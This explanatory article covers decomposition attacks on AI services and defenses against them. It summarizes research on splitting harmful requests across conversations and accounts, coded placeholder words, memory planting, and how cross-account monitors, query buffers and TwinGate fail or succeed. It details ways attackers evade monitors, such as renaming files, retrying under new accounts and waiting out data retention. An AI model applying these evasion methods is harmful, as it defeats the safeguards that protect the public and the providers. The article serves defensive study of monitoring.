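Some users are also charged for requests that are blocked by mistake. If a classifier stops Fable 5 in the middle of an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the part already written. If it stops the model before the first word, Anthropic charges for requests about biology, AI development and model copying, but not for cybersecurity requests. The company says these charges are meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It chose those three topics because they had the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026.

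## What happens when the parts are spread over separate conversations or accounts?

A coded request usually fails if the code is defined in a different conversation, because the model can't decode it. A decomposition attack still works, because the attacker combines the answers outside the service. Spreading the parts over several accounts also hides the connection between them. Monitors that compare accounts catch some of these attacks, but they can't reliably tell one attacker with three accounts from three unrelated users without evidence of who combines the answers.

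### What a code needs

In a new conversation, the model no longer has the definitions that the birdhouse request relies on. Honest users run into the same limit. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) describes people who referred to earlier chats as if the model could read them. One explained that their laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the model responded as if it could see that conversation and offered to continue. If a model did the same with a code it had never received, it would produce nothing useful to an attacker.

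The attacker can paste the definitions into every new conversation, but then a conversation-level monitor receives them too. Whichever account sends the coded request must also supply the definitions, so extra accounts offer little benefit beyond replacing a banned one.

### Saved memory and shared files

Memory features could carry a definition into a later conversation. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system converts the new request and all saved notes into embeddings, ranks the notes by similarity to the request, and adds the top few to the model's context. A note that "birdhouse" means "paper" would probably rank high for a request about a birdhouse. Notes about "build" and "interesting" might rank too low to be added, which would leave the model with only part of the code.

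No published study seems to have tested a code stored in memory, though Zhang, Chen and colleagues came close. In their tests, a user first plants harmless-looking background, such as a hobby or a project, and later makes a harmful request that fits it. Across six models, the average success rate for the harmful requests rose from 3.1% without memory to between 19% and 23% with it, depending on which of four memory systems was used. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate rose from 0% to between 17.5% and 22%.

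The harmful request was still in plain words, so the planted notes only made it seem more legitimate. The comparison also doesn't show how much the planting added, because ordinary memories have a similar effect. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, gave models truthful, innocent memories of a user's daily life and found more harmful answers in all 25 combinations of model and memory system. The smallest rise was from 23.1% to 26.8%, and the largest was from 9.0% to 30.9%. The effect was strongest when the memories and the request shared a theme. Mem0, a system that stores more abstract notes, weakened safety least. Abstract notes would also be more likely to lose the exact pair of words that a code depends on.

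A model could also apply a stored definition where the user doesn't want it. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on requests where a saved memory was irrelevant, and the median model used the memory inappropriately in 53% of cases. Someone who had saved the birdhouse code might later ask about a real birdhouse and get advice on academic writing.

Other research concerns outsiders who plant instructions in the memory an agent keeps for a user. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), agents built on several models retrieved planted memories in later sessions 60% to 89% of the time. *MemHarmBench* (2026) exposes an agent to an instruction in one session and tests its effect in another, where the original text is absent. *Bad Memory* (2026) runs a similar test on the project files that coding agents load automatically. Either design would suit a harmless test of stored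 codes, in which a user saves a word's definition in one session and uses the word in the next.

Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, notes that information can also persist without any memory feature, through database entries, shared files and task queues. In one of the paper's examples, a secret value from a settings file reappears in a later session as neutral prose in a weekly digest. By then nothing marks the text as secret, and a third session sends it out with a status update.

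A monitor that reads only the chat would miss a definition stored in any of these places, but a monitor that reads all the text can still miss attacks. Azarafrooz tested one detector that judged each session separately and another that read the full log of all sessions. Both lost about half their recall on attacks rewritten to look milder within each session. The full log fit easily into the second detector's context, so missing text doesn't explain its loss. A third detector, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, did better. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each of its two sets, and used only Claude models as judges.

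### A record of one user's queries

Decomposition calls for a defense that tracks queries across conversations. Brown and colleagues, whose split-up biology questions got past GPT-5 about half the time, also tested ways to detect the attacker. Llama Guard 3, classifying one query at a time, had an AUC of 0.60 on the parts of split questions, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on a fifth of the test prompts raised the AUC to 0.76 on the parts of split questions and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

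The simplest stateful defense gives a classifier the user's most recent queries. An attacker can defeat this by asking enough harmless questions to push the revealing ones out of the window. Brown and colleagues therefore built a buffer that keeps the most suspicious queries instead of the latest:

1. A classifier scores each query for harm.
2. The buffer keeps up to 30 queries with the highest scores, from a history of 10 to 400.
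3. A second model reads those queries together and judges whether the user is harmful.
4. If so, the service refuses the user's later requests.

With the buffer, the AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.79 for the trained Llama Guard and from 0.71 to 0.86 for the larger Llama 3 70B. Using the buffer requires working out what thirty queries have in common, which probably explains why the stronger model gained more.

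These results are still far from usable. At 90% recall, 81% to 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong. Brown and colleagues call this share the "false-positive rate", but that term usually means the share of harmless cases that get flagged, which their figures don't give. Among real users, where attackers are probably much rarer, an even larger share of the flags would be wrong.

When one query in a hundred was harmful, only 1.5% of the flags from judging queries separately were correct, compared with 13% for the buffer. However, the first figure seems to count queries while the second counts users, so the AUCs are a fairer comparison.

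The buffer, like a running total, depends on queries that look suspicious on their own, so it would probably work poorly against a code. It also requires the provider to trace all the queries to one user, so an attacker can avoid it by switching accounts.

### Linking requests across accounts

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that doesn't depend on a shared account. It scores how suspicious each request looks, then groups the request with similar ones from other users. If the request looks suspicious enough, or its group contains enough suspicious activity from different sessions, a language model reads the most suspicious examples together and decides whether to block the request. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

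The researchers tested the monitor on cyberattacks that one agent had divided among other agents, each with a fresh context, and hid the attacks among harmless conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
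| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Comparing accounts helped, but even the harder test had one harmful conversation for every hundred harmless ones. On a service where one conversation in ten thousand is harmful, unrelated requests would make up far more of each cluster. The researchers report that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows and that the monitor doesn't solve the problem.

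Six testers with full access to the monitor then attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user IDs. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters. Placeholders might similarly help someone who splits a task across accounts. If one account calls the target a "birdhouse" and another calls it a "lamp", their requests may no longer look related. The researchers responded by comparing each request with several nearby clusters instead of one, but they didn't test deliberate codes.

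In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) linked requests without any account information. They trained an encoder to place parts of the same harmful task close together, even when they concern different subjects. A second, untrained encoder reduces false alarms about harmless users who share a topic. On their own data, which included 8,681 harmful goals, the system caught more than 76% of harmful goals and flagged under 0.2% of harmless requests.

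### Two worlds with the same traffic

A few months later, *TwinGate*'s lead author, Bowen Sun, published a much less hopeful analysis with other colleagues, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes two ways of grouping requests. A *linkable group* contains the requests that the service can connect, for example because they come from the same account. An *access coalition* contains the requests whose answers end up with the same person or team. A defense depends on knowing the access coalition, but the service can observe only the linkable group.

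Suppose three new accounts ask for a cake recipe, a playlist and the wording of an invitation. The accounts could belong to three strangers, or to one host who combines the answers into a surprise party. The messages, accounts and timing are identical in both cases, so a monitor that relies only on them will make the same decisions in both. To prevent the party, it must block at least one request, which means it would also refuse a stranger who made that request.

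A more capable classifier can't remove the ambiguity about who combines the answers. Embeddings, model activations and the answers all come from the same requests, so they add no information about this.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues then calculated the best possible defense against an attacker who follows a fixed plan and never retries. Suppose that, besides the host, 30 people ask for a cake recipe, 20 for a playlist and 10 for an invitation. The defender has to block only one part to stop the party, and invitations are the cheapest because blocking them affects only 10 other people. If the defender tosses a coin and blocks all invitation requests only on heads, the party goes ahead half the time and an average of 5 harmless requests fail. In general, the lowest possible success rate is

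max(0, 1 − B/D),

where B is the average number of harmless requests blocked. D adds up, over all the tasks, the number of harmless requests for the part of each task that is cheapest to block. Here D is 10.

This formula applies when harmless users look as new as the attacker. If all 10 harmless invitation requests came from one stationery shop with a long-standing account, the service could accept the shop's requests and block newcomers. It would block at most the shop's first request. A useful defense therefore exists when harmless users of the same capabilities return in recognizable groups, but not when they look as new as the attacker.

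In the researchers' data, a defense that knew exactly what each request provided could stop every attack only by blocking some harmless requests for the same capabilities. It had to block 17.5% of them if all users looked new, but only 0.8% if each capability had one recognizable group of regular users. Between these extremes, when harmless users were randomly assigned to groups, a defense that blocked 1% of the harmless requests typically let about 80% of attacks through. The 0.8% figure no longer holds once attackers can retry after a refusal.

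### Ninety-one tasks and ten policies

To test real defenses, Sun, Zhao and colleagues generated programming tasks for a sealed test environment. They kept tasks that commercial models refused and that an unguarded local model could complete only by sending harmless-looking requests to a guarded model. The main set has 91 tasks, divided into 365 parts, and 11,393 matched harmless requests, each for one of those parts in an ordinary context. The researchers checked the harmless requests by running the resulting code through the same tests.

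They allowed a policy to deny at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of unrelated background traffic. The table shows the results for test tasks when the attacker had one attempt.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% |
| Four policies, including *TwinGate* and a version of the clustering monitor | 100% | 0% |
| A judge that reads a running summary of requests | 97.6% | 0.64% |
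| Three policies that exceeded the 1% cap | 93.9% to 94.6% | 1.32% to 1.42% |
| A policy told exactly what each request provides | 0% | 22.3% |

Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a cap. *TwinGate* could block some attacks and meet the cap for matched requests, but only at settings that blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic. That is far above the 0.2% in its own test, perhaps because these tasks differ from its training data.

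Five of the eight practical defenses could separate requests for the relevant capabilities from background traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher, so poor recognition of these requests doesn't explain the failures. A hypothetical defense that could also identify who combined the answers would stop every attack without denying any harmless requests.

The conclusion depends partly on the caps. If matched requests were 1% of all harmless traffic, denying 22.3% of them would affect only about 0.2% of harmless requests overall. On a separate set of unfamiliar tasks, the judge with the running summary let through only 2.5% of attacks. It denied 64.7% of matched requests but less than 0.1% of background traffic. A provider can therefore stop many of these attacks if it is willing to withhold a specialized capability from most of the people who ask for it, as Anthropic does with its broad blocks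 on virology and penetration testing. This also denies the capability to people who need it for their work.

The experiment also doesn't measure how often real attackers use accounts that the provider can't connect. Anthropic uncovered the 2025 espionage campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions, so those attackers evidently left enough traces to link their work. Anthropic then banned the accounts involved. The matched requests in the experiment are also synthetic, so the real mix of new and returning users could be easier for a defender than the study's hardest case.

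### Identity, cost and privacy

Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest adding evidence or controls that the requests alone can't provide, including reliable identity, costs for new accounts and limits on how people use the answers.

Identity checks can reveal that several accounts belong to one person. Brown and colleagues suggest that AI companies could borrow from the "know your customer" rules that require banks to verify their clients' identities. But an AI provider would then hold users' official names alongside their questions about illness, debts and politics. People without accepted documents would lose access, and a leak could endanger people under repressive governments. Identity checks also would not expose several real people working together or an attacker using stolen accounts. Credentials that prove a person has only one account without revealing a name would reduce the privacy risk,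 but they would not help detect people working together.

Charging for new accounts requires less personal information, but the fee would have to be high to deter attackers. The tasks in the experiment had about four parts on average, so a fee of $20 per account would add only about $80 to a typical attack without retries. A criminal group could easily pay that, while a student might not be able to afford even one account. Limiting how many requests a new account can make would slow attackers down without a fee, but it would also restrict honest newcomers.

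Providers can control how people use answers most effectively with agents. If the provider runs the code itself, it can restrict which tools and systems the agent reaches, but it can't restrict what a user does with text copied into a notebook.

Cross-account monitoring also requires providers to keep data for longer. If a provider deletes its records after 30 days, an attacker can wait until day 31 to ask for the second part. Brown and colleagues' buffer needs only 30 queries per user, but they are the most alarming ones, and a file of them could misrepresent and embarrass a nurse or a crime novelist. *TwinGate* doesn't need names or accounts, but it has to compare requests from all users. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends explicit controls on what an AI system writes to memory, keeps, retrieves and deletes. Providers adopting such controls would have to decide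 whether a monitor may keep a note that the user has deleted.

If identity checks applied only to sensitive capabilities, most users would never face them. A penetration tester could prove once that a client had authorized the work. Verified professionals who return regularly would also form recognizable groups, which make a useful defense possible, and an attacker would find it harder to retry under a new identity. But a researcher at a small laboratory with no track record would still look much like an attacker's new account, and would probably be refused more often than an established institution.
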